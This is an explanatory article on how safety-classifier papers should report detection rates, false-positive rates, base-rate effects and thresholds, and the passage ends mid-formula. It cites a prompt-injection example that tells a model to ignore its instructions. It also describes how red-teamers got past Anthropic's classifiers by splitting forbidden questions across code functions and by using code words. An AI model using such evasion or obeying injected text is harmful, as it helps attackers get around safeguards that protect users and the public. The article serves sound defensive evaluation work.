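# Which Metrics Safety Classifier Papers Should Report to Support Claims About Deployment

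## What a safety classifier is and what its error rates mean

A safety classifier is a program that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and flags any that look like attacks or harmful content. Most are machine-learning models, usually much smaller than the model they guard, although a list of forbidden phrases would also count. The systems they guard are mostly large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that read email or write code for a user. Researchers also call these classifiers detectors, guardrails or monitors.

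Papers that introduce a new classifier often summarize its performance in one number and then claim it is fit for deployment. To judge whether the number supports that claim, a reader has to know which kind of error it reflects and how such errors affect the people who use the system.

### What the classifiers look at

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse, such as help making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them when a user asks it to process that material. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark and detector for injections, gives the example of a summarising tool that receives the Declaration of Independence with an extra sentence at the end, telling the model to ignore its instructions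 and output the word "Injected". That output is harmless, but the extra sentence is still an attack because it overrides the instructions of whoever built the tool. Toxicity classifiers are built to detect hateful, threatening or sexual text, whether or not any trick is involved.

"Benign" has no fixed meaning across the field. Jacob and colleagues count a toxic request as benign if it contains no injection. Flagging that request would be a false positive on their benchmark but a true positive on a toxicity benchmark.

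The simplest arrangement is to check only the prompt, and a second classifier can check the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past such a pair at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One method splits a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and has the model reassemble it. Another has the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the reply looks innocent without the prompt. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but a count of only 2 makes that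 ratio uncertain.

Some classifiers, such as linear probes, read a model's internal activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model already computes while producing a reply, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them. This takes very little extra compute, which is why Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic before running anything that needs more compute.

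A classifier meant to catch prompt injections should check the material the model retrieves. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the checks cover files, web search results, connected apps and the model's memory, so content the user never typed can trigger them. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess images and audio as well as text.

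Who runs the classifier also matters. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer, who screens only the queries to one application, from a model provider, who screens everyone's queries. The provider has the harder job because its traffic includes ordinary chat. Users rarely attack themselves, so nearly every chat message flagged as an injection is a false alarm.

### What a flag sets off

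The plainest response is to block the request and refuse, which is what Jacob and colleagues assume. Providers now do a good deal else.

A flag may only trigger a second check. In the system Cunningham and colleagues built, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two together refuse 0.05% of traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which classifiers on the model's activations pause the reply, a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, and the reply then resumes or stops. According to an OpenAI support page, the user sees a delay, followed by either the answer or a notice that the content can't be shown.

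A system may also send a flagged request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and told users each time. Developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal by default, sometimes partway through a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows them how to set up the switch to another model themselves.

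In the most severe cases, flags count against an account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to a model after enough suspicious activity. If the customer labels its end users individually, OpenAI can cut off a single end user after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

A classifier's error rate means little unless readers know what the system does with flagged traffic. Sending 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier would add a modest amount of computation, while refusing that much traffic would make a product close to unusable.

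### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers output a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a label such as "attack" or "benign". The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags items that score above it. Each item then has one of four outcomes: an attack that the classifier flags (a true positive, TP), a benign item that it flags (a false positive, FP), an attack that it misses (a false negative, FN) or a benign item that it lets through (a true negative, TN). The basic metrics are all ratios computed from the counts of these four outcomes.

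- Detection rate, also called true-positive rate (TPR) or recall: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attacks that the classifier flags.
- False-positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that it flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
- Flag rate: (TP + FP) / all items, the share of traffic that it flags, rightly or wrongly.
- Base rate: (TP + FN) / all items, the share of traffic that consists of attacks.
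- Accuracy: (TP + TN) / all items, the share of items that it gets right.
- F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of those two.

In this example, a classifier scores ten items, five of them attacks. The attacks score 0.96, 0.91, 0.77, 0.55 and 0.30, and the benign items score 0.84, 0.62, 0.41, 0.18 and 0.07. Four thresholds give the following results.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign items flagged | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
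|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 70% | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 70% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 67% | 70% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 63% | 70% | 0.77 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, although the classifier in the first row never flags an innocent user and the one in the last row flags most of them. F1 varies between rows and is highest in the last.

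The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold drops past one item at a time, each attack moves the curve up by a fifth and each benign item moves it right by a fifth. With these ten items, the curve goes up twice, then right, up, right, up, right, up, and finally right twice to the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC, also written AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. Here the attack scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.76. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs at the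 one threshold an operator will use.

The operating point is that one threshold and the pair of error rates it produces. Jacob and colleagues ran PromptGuard, Meta's injection and jailbreak detector, on their benchmark at three operating points. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign items. These rates fell to 17.0% and 1.8% at 0.999, and to 12.8% and 1.0% at 0.99988. The scores evidently cluster near 1, so a threshold that looks extremely strict may be moderate. They also object to the default on principle, because flagging whatever looks more likely than not to be an attack gives false alarms and misses equal weight. That suits a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign items but is a poor fit for real traffic.

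Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. A common shortcut, for example, is to ask an LLM whether a prompt is malicious and use its yes-or-no answer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of malicious-prompt classifiers, treats each wording of that question as a single fixed operating point. With one wording, which asked the LLM to act as a security analyst, the LLM caught 93% of attacks but also flagged 40.6% of the benign prompts in one dataset and 91.1% of the benign emails in another.

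F1 is still the usual headline metric for guardrails, but it combines two kinds of error that an operator would want to see separately. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) recommends reporting precision and recall separately because a wrongful block takes some of a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a real violation through. The guardrail it measured had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688, for an F1 of 0.71. A guardrail that missed nothing but was wrong in nearly half its flags (precision 0.55, recall 1.00) would also have an F1 of 0.71. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives F1 scores as its main results and puts the error rates in an appendix. One version of its guardrail has an F1 of 68.8 on ToxicChat, a toxicity detection dataset of user messages to a chatbot. Its recall was 87.9% and its precision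 was 56.5%, so more than four in ten of its flags were wrong.

### An example service

Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks and 999,900 are benign. The base rate of attacks is then 0.01%. These numbers are invented, and operators seldom know their own base rate precisely, but most have to assume that attacks make up far less of their traffic than the 50% in a balanced test set.

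Accuracy is useless at this base rate because a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows the same detector's precision shifting by more than a factor of ten as the base rate changes, while its AUC stays the same.

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, the share of real queries their system would have refused. On the example service, that rate would produce 500 flags a day. At most 100 of those could be attacks, so between 400 and 500 would be false alarms, and the false-positive rate would be between 0.04% and 0.05%. The flag rate is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate when attacks are this rare, but not when attacks are common or when the classifier covers a topic that many people ask about for good reasons.

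That second case depends on what the operator means to block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a deliberate safety margin of biology questions that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. It counts very low-risk requests in that margin as false positives. Writing about the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. Read strictly, this definition excludes requests in the margin, so the false-positive rate could fall without any change to the classifier.

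### Research claims and deployment claims

A research claim compares methods under fixed conditions, such as "this method ranks attacks better than that one on this dataset," and a figure such as AUC can support it. For example, Jacob and colleagues report that their detector catches 65.3% of the injections in their benchmark at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, against 9.4% for PromptGuard. Such a comparison can be sound and still give little information about how a detector will perform in a particular product. PromptGuard's developers had reported a detection rate of 71% at a false-positive rate of 1% on their own data, but Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8% at the same false-positive rate on theirs.

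A deployment claim is a prediction of what will happen when an operator switches the classifier on. It must specify the traffic, the attacker, how many attacks the classifier catches, how many benign items it flags, and what happens to a flagged item. For the example service, the claim might be that the classifier flags one in 2,000 benign exchanges in a week of the service's own traffic at the live threshold, that it catches 70% of attacks by testers who had a month to study it, and that each flagged exchange goes to a second model, which decides whether to refuse.

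Published claims usually lack some of this. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences against poisoned documents, which attackers plant where an LLM will retrieve them, and found 12 with no reported false-positive rate at the operating point intended for deployment. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitoring system has a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a test set of deliberately difficult cases, but gives no false-positive rate alongside these figures. Anthropic reports that an update to Fable 5's biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no recall figure.

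Rates are also hard to compare when they use different units. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 0.05% of queries. If a session had twenty exchanges and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would be roughly 0.26% of exchanges, which is about five times the 0.05% figure rather than a hundred times. The comparison is also imperfect because Fable 5's classifiers cover far more topics, including most of biology and chemistry.

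The word "caught" needs the same care. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that work from a model's activations, treats its detection rate as the share of attack prompts flagged, not as a measure of harm prevented. The study checked the labels of two well-known jailbreak benchmarks by hand and found that they did not reliably show whether a reply was of any real use to an attacker.

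*Constitutional Classifiers++* comes closest of these examples to a full deployment claim. The traffic is a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored in a shadow deployment, where the classifier runs alongside the live system without acting on it. The attackers are red-teamers who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, and a flag at the final stage means refusal. The paper doesn't give a detection rate for these attacks. It reports that the red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That count is arguably more useful than a detection rate for a defence meant to stop a determined expert, but it cannot be compared with another paper's TPR.

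## How the share of attacks in real traffic sets the false alarms you can afford

On the example service, which has 100 attacks among 1,000,000 exchanges a day, a classifier that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign exchanges would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 benign exchanges daily. About one in 112 flagged exchanges would be an attack, a precision of 0.9%. The same detection and false alarm rates would look respectable in most papers, and on a balanced test set they would give a precision of 98.9%.

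### Precision from the two error rates

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an item is an attack once the classifier has flagged it. Let π stand for the base rate, and draw one exchange at random. The chance that it is an attack and the classifier flags it is π × TPR. The chance that it is benign and the classifier flags it anyway is (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the attacks' share of that total:

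precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The table applies this to the example service, holding the detection rate at 90%.

| FPR | Attacks flagged per day | Benign exchanges flagged per day | Precision on the service | Precision on a balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% | 99.99% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 99.999% |

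Cutting the false-positive rate a thousandfold reduces the share of the service's flags that are false alarms from almost all to almost none. On the balanced test set, the same cut lowers that share by only about one percentage point, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged item is an attack equal the odds before the flag multiplied by TPR/FPR. For the classifier with a 1% false-positive rate, TPR/FPR is 90. The odds on the service start at 1 to 9,999, so a flag raises them to about 1 to 111. On a balanced test set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and a flag raises them to 90 to 1.

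Readers can apply this formula to published error rates. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise LLMs, reports that the injection detector PIGuard catches 92.1% of injections at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while Lakera Guard catches 95.6% at 14.4%. With one attack in 10,000 items, PIGuard's precision would be about 3% and Lakera Guard's about 0.07%. The detector that Jacob and colleagues built, which catches 65.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would reach about 6%. The benchmarks differ, so these figures don't rank the products, but they show that precision depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, raising detection from 90% to 100% would raise precision on the example service only from 8.3% to 9.1%.

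Precision alone isn't enough either. PromptGuard detects 9.4% of attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would give it a precision of 0.9% on the service. The classifier that detects 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate would have the same precision, but it would catch 90 attacks a day instead of 9.

Some papers also report the share of unflagged items that are benign. When attacks are rare, this share is always high, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier works. On the example service, 99.99% of all exchanges are benign. The share is 99.999% among the exchanges that the classifier with a 1% false-positive rate leaves unflagged.

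### The false-positive rate that a wanted precision requires

An operator who knows what precision they need can rearrange the formula:

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1. When attacks are rare, π / (1 − π) is nearly π, so the allowable false-positive rate is roughly the detection rate times the base rate. For the example service at 90% detection, the limit is 0.009%, or one benign exchange in about 11,000. A precision of 90% requires one-ninth of that rate, about 0.001%. If a precision of 10% is enough, the limit rises to about 0.08%.

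Security researchers faced this problem long before LLMs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. The paper's opening example is a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

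Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and has two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He compared these requirements with published tests and found that several systems had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to the required rate.

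He said he had assumed the base rate because real figures were hard to get. He also knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will put up with, so he borrowed from studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships. They suggested to him that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts were false. He therefore rejected a simple daily quota of false alarms. One officer might be able to check 100 a day, but would soon stop looking if only two real alerts came with them.

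Two decades later, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) still found the base-rate fallacy in 10% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half used performance measures that were, at least in part, unsuited to the application. The paper gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Its ROC curve looks excellent, but with 100 benign items for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers whose papers they had reviewed. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy is frequent in security papers, but only 46% thought it easy to avoid.

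### Measures that move with the test set

Like precision, other metrics depend on the share of attacks researchers put in the test set. In the next table, only that share changes, while the classifier keeps a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives into one number with a maximum of 1.

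| Attacks in the test set | Precision | F1 | MCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98.1% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 98.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 99.0% |

As attacks become rarer, accuracy rises but precision collapses. F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.02, so F1 scores from test sets with different shares of attacks are not comparable. Arp and colleagues recommend MCC when a test set contains an inflated share of attacks, but the second-to-last column shows that MCC also depends on that share. Operators can't use it to predict performance at a base rate of 0.01% unless someone recalculates it for that rate.

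The area under the precision-recall curve, which many researchers recommend for rare events, also depends on the share of attacks. The curve plots precision against detection rate at every threshold, and a classifier that scores items at random gets an area roughly equal to the share of attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports this effect in detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls for signs that an injection has taken it over. One simple detector had an area of 0.52 with 10% attacks, 0.23 with 2% and 0.16 with 1%, while its ROC AUC stayed at 0.879.

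Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector of hijacked sessions whose AUC would be considered good. At the threshold they fixed on training data, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. With 2% attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. With 0.1% attacks, its precision was 0.4%. They also audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both classes, and none of the eleven studies varied that share.

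Injection detectors that read text show the same drop in precision. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. They calculated its precision as 89.3% with nine benign prompts for every injection, and 7.0% with 999. Both figures imply a TPR/FPR ratio of about 75, so precision would be about 0.7% at the example service's base rate.

An author can measure the detection rate and false-positive rate on a test set with any share of attacks, then calculate precision for any other share without new data. This works because neither rate changes when only the share of attacks changes. Abbasi and colleagues do the same for the area under the precision-recall curve by recalculating precision at each threshold for a stated share of attacks.

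The calculation assumes that the benign items in the test set resemble those in real traffic. The simple detector in their study flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of the "hard negatives", benign sessions meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. A paper that reports precision should therefore state the assumed base rate and the kind of benign traffic used to measure the false-positive rate.

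### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection is that researchers usually don't know how common attacks will be. Abbasi and colleagues call the share of hijacked sessions small and unknown, and there is little public evidence on how common other attacks are.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. A search for typical injection phrases returned mostly harmless text, such as research papers and blog posts that explain injections. The team then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage fit the page's subject, and people checked the results. Many of the remaining injections were pranks, business promotions or instructions telling AI agents to stay away, and a small number were meant to steal data. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published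 no rate per page, and such a rate wouldn't show the share of attacks in an agent's traffic, since agents don't visit web pages at random.

For jailbreaks, a refusal rate can at least set an upper limit on the share of attacks in traffic. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on production traffic, which guards against help with weapons of mass destruction, would have refused 0.05% of queries, so it caught attacks in at most 1 query in 2,000. If it caught half of all attempts, the base rate was at most 1 in 1,000. The true figure could be far lower, because some or nearly all of those refusals may have been false alarms. The paper's 0.05% counts every refused query, but Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would set no upper limit on attacks.

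An author who can't name a single base rate can still report precision over a range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends. The results below are for a detection rate of 90%.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
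| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Each time attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep precision the same. If a table takes too much space, an author can give the base rate at which half of flagged inputs would be attacks, which is FPR / (FPR + TPR). For 90% detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that base rate is 1 in 901. Readers who believe attacks are much rarer than that can expect most flags to be false alarms.

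The range should also reflect the uncertainty in the error rates. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that asks an LLM whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 3.8% of benign ones on one benchmark, which implies a precision of 32% if 2% of sessions are attacks. The 95% interval for that precision was 20% to 59%, largely because the benchmark had only 392 benign sessions. On a second benchmark, the same monitor flagged 31% of non-attack sessions, and its implied precision was 5%.

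An operator is better placed than an author, because an operator has logs. It is tempting to work back from the flag rate, using

π = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

but this breaks down just where it would be most useful. With 90% detection and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the example service flags 0.109% of its traffic, and the formula correctly returns a base rate of 0.01%. If the operator believed that the false-positive rate was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. Reading a random sample of the flagged exchanges works better. If 25 of 300 turn out to be attacks, precision is about 8%, and of roughly 1,090 flags a day about 90 are correct. Getting from there to the total number of attacks still requires a detection rate for the attacks that real users send, which may differ from the rate on test attacks.

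Base rates also change over time. Arp and colleagues warn that changes in attackers' behaviour alter the ratio between classes. Modest changes do little harm to a forecast. If attacks on the example service grew by 32%, the rise Google saw on the web, precision at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would go from 8.3% to 10.6%. But a single person with a script could add 10,000 attacks in a day and push precision above 90%, with nearly all the correct flags belonging to one account. The day after, precision would be back at 8%. An average over both days would not reflect precision on either day, so an operator should report precision by day and count attacking accounts as well as attacks.

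An attacker can also exploit low precision. Axelsson repeats old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because staff who are used to false alarms will respond half-heartedly to a real one.

### What a false alarm costs

Precision measures what share of the flags someone has to handle are real attacks. On the example service, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 wrongly flagged exchanges a day. If a person spent three minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. A team that could read 200 flags a day, 90 of them attacks, would have room for 110 false alarms, so the false-positive rate could be at most 0.011%.

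How often an innocent user is wrongly flagged depends on the false-positive rate and hardly at all on the base rate. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day would be wrongly flagged about every five days at a rate of 1%, every 50 days at 0.1% and every 500 days at 0.01%. Users might therefore tolerate a classifier that refuses automatically and has a precision of 8%, even though a person reviewing the same flags would find that precision far too low.

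That calculation changes when a system checks many items for each task. An agent may read dozens of web pages and files for one task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which tests injection detectors on the output of agents' tools, reports both the false alarm rate per output and the share of clean tasks with at least one flagged output. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per output would interrupt 18% of clean tasks with 20 outputs each.

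Acting only on repeated flags reduces false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that where hackers are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Suppose a provider reviews an account only after three flags in 20 exchanges. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, about 0.1% of innocent users would reach three flags. But real errors cluster, since a chemistry teacher whose first question sets off the classifier will probably set it off again.

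Another way to reduce false alarms is to check less traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks make up a larger share. It adds that more false alarms may be acceptable when a flag leads to calling a customer back before such a transfer than when it blocks a routine call. Suppose that all 100 attacks on the example service occurred among the 20,000 exchanges in which an agent sends data to an outsider. Checking only those, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would give 90 correct flags and 20 false ones, a precision of 82%. However, the classifier would miss any attack that did its damage without sending data to an outsider.

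### Sending flags to a second check

Precision can be very low if a flag leads only to another automatic check. In one version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a small model screened every exchange and passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger classifier. On the example service, that would be 100,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 100 attacks were among them, the small model's precision would be 0.1%. That would be far too low for refusing requests, but the main constraint on a screen is compute. The small model used about a third as much compute per exchange as the stronger classifier, but it accounted for 77% of the system's total because it ran on every exchange.

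The base rate of attacks for the stronger classifier is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it caught 90% of the attacks passed to it and flagged 1% of the benign exchanges, it would flag 90 attacks and 999 benign exchanges. The whole system's false-positive rate would be 0.1%, the product of 10% and 1%.

That product is valid only if the 1% was measured on escalated exchanges, which the small model has already flagged. Suppose instead that a paper measures the stronger classifier on ordinary traffic, finds a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and multiplies by 10% to claim 0.01% for the system. This is correct only if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. If the small model also flags every benign exchange that the stronger classifier wrongly flags, the system's true rate is still 0.1%, ten times the claim, and the two-stage design has saved computation without improving precision. Cunningham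 and colleagues found that a linear probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This is encouraging, but they measured it on jailbreak attempts, so it is weak evidence about whether the models share false positives.

Detection can only fall from one stage to the next, because the stronger classifier never sees an attack that the screen lets through. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the system catches about 90%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set the small screening model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples.

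The later production version used a probe as its screen, and the final score cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe flagged. A paper that reported the precision of the probe alone would make a useful component look like a failure.

### Putting a price on both errors

The trade-off between misses and false alarms comes down to a short formula. Let M be the cost of missing an attack and F the cost of a false flag. The expected cost per exchange is

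π × (1 − TPR) × M + (1 − π) × FPR × F

An example classifier can run at a low or a high threshold. At the low threshold, it detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, which on the example service means 10 missed attacks and 9,999 false flags a day. At the high threshold, it detects 60% of attacks with a 0.01% false-positive rate, which means 40 missed attacks and 100 false flags a day. The low threshold catches 30 more attacks but raises about 9,900 more false flags, so it is the better choice if a missed attack does more than 330 times as much harm as a false flag.

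How much a missed attack must cost to justify the low threshold depends on how the system responds to a flag, as some invented prices illustrate. If a false flag triggers an automatic check costing a fifth of a cent, the low threshold saves money whenever a missed attack costs more than 66 cents. If a person reviews the flag for $2, a missed attack must cost more than $660. If the system refuses the request and the operator loses $20 of business, a missed attack must cost more than $6,600. If attacks were ten times rarer, each of these break-even costs would be ten times higher.

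An item with probability p of being an attack is worth flagging if p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, where M is the loss from a missed attack and F is the loss from a false flag. This means p must be greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is about 0.1%. Precision averaged over all flagged items can mislead here, because it may be well above the cut-off even when the lowest-scoring flagged items are well below it.

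M should count only the harm that a flag prevents. Abbasi and colleagues study a setup where an analyst reads the agent's records after the session has ended, so a correct flag identifies a hijacked session but comes too late to stop the data theft. A miss then loses only the chance to limit the damage, so fewer false alarms are worth tolerating.

Researchers can rarely supply M and F. The operator knows what reviewers are paid and can estimate how many customers a wrongful refusal drives away. It can probably also put a figure on M for an injection that sends spam. For help with a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the operator. A company that counted only its own losses would set M far too low, so governments have a reason to help set it. Researchers can report both error rates at several thresholds, since an operator with a cheap second check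 will want a different threshold than an operator that refuses outright.

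## How to report the detection rate at a low false-positive rate

An operator who has worked out how many false alarms it can tolerate will want to know what share of attacks a classifier catches within that limit. Researchers report this as the detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR), such as "65% TPR at 0.1% FPR". Producing a reliable figure takes four steps.

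1. Divide the number of false alarms the operator can handle by the number of benign items it expects. This gives the highest acceptable FPR.
2. Score a set of benign items that played no part in training, and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit.
3. Freeze that threshold.
4. Run the classifier on separate test data. Report the share of attacks it flags and the share of benign items it flags, with counts and a confidence interval for each, and plot the ROC curve with the FPR on a logarithmic axis.

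On the example service, the review team that can handle 110 false alarms a day needs an FPR of at most 0.011%. An operator willing to refuse 1,000 innocent requests a day can accept an FPR of 0.1%.

### The argument from privacy research

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for this metric in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had mostly scored such attacks by their accuracy on a balanced test set or by AUC.

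Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone. They also tested a simple real attack, which guesses that the examples a model fits best were in its training data. Its accuracy was 60%, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it detected 0% of the training examples. It was good at recognising examples that were not in the training data, which is of little use to an attacker looking for those that were.

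"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, with the detection rate at one low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, as an optional summary. It prefers this to precision because precision depends on the share of training-set members in the population, which is often unknown. A safety classifier's precision likewise depends on the base rate of attacks, which is also often unknown.

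The argument from privacy attacks is a good reason to measure a safety classifier's detection rate at a low FPR, but it doesn't justify accepting a low detection rate there. A privacy attack that exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded, even if it misses many others, but a safety classifier that catches only 0.1% of attacks with certainty is inadequate for almost any use an operator would have for it.

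The logarithmic axis matters because a linear one puts every FPR below 1% in the leftmost hundredth of the plot. On a logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100%, that range fills half the width. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so with n benign items the curve has to start at 1/n, the smallest nonzero FPR measurable on that data.

### Setting the threshold

If an author sets the threshold so that the FPR on held-out benign items just meets the limit, the true FPR will exceed the limit about half the time, even when new items come from the same source. With a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 benign items, for example, this method puts the threshold where exactly ten items score above it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) demonstrates the problem on 1,000 simulated datasets, setting each threshold to give an FPR of at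 most 5% on the sample. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the FPR over several parts of the data, did no better. The highest scores in a sample are about as likely to be too low as too high, and a threshold that just fits them is off in the same direction.

Their remedy is a safety margin. Sort the n benign scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. If α is the limit, the chance that the true FPR exceeds it is at most

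v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

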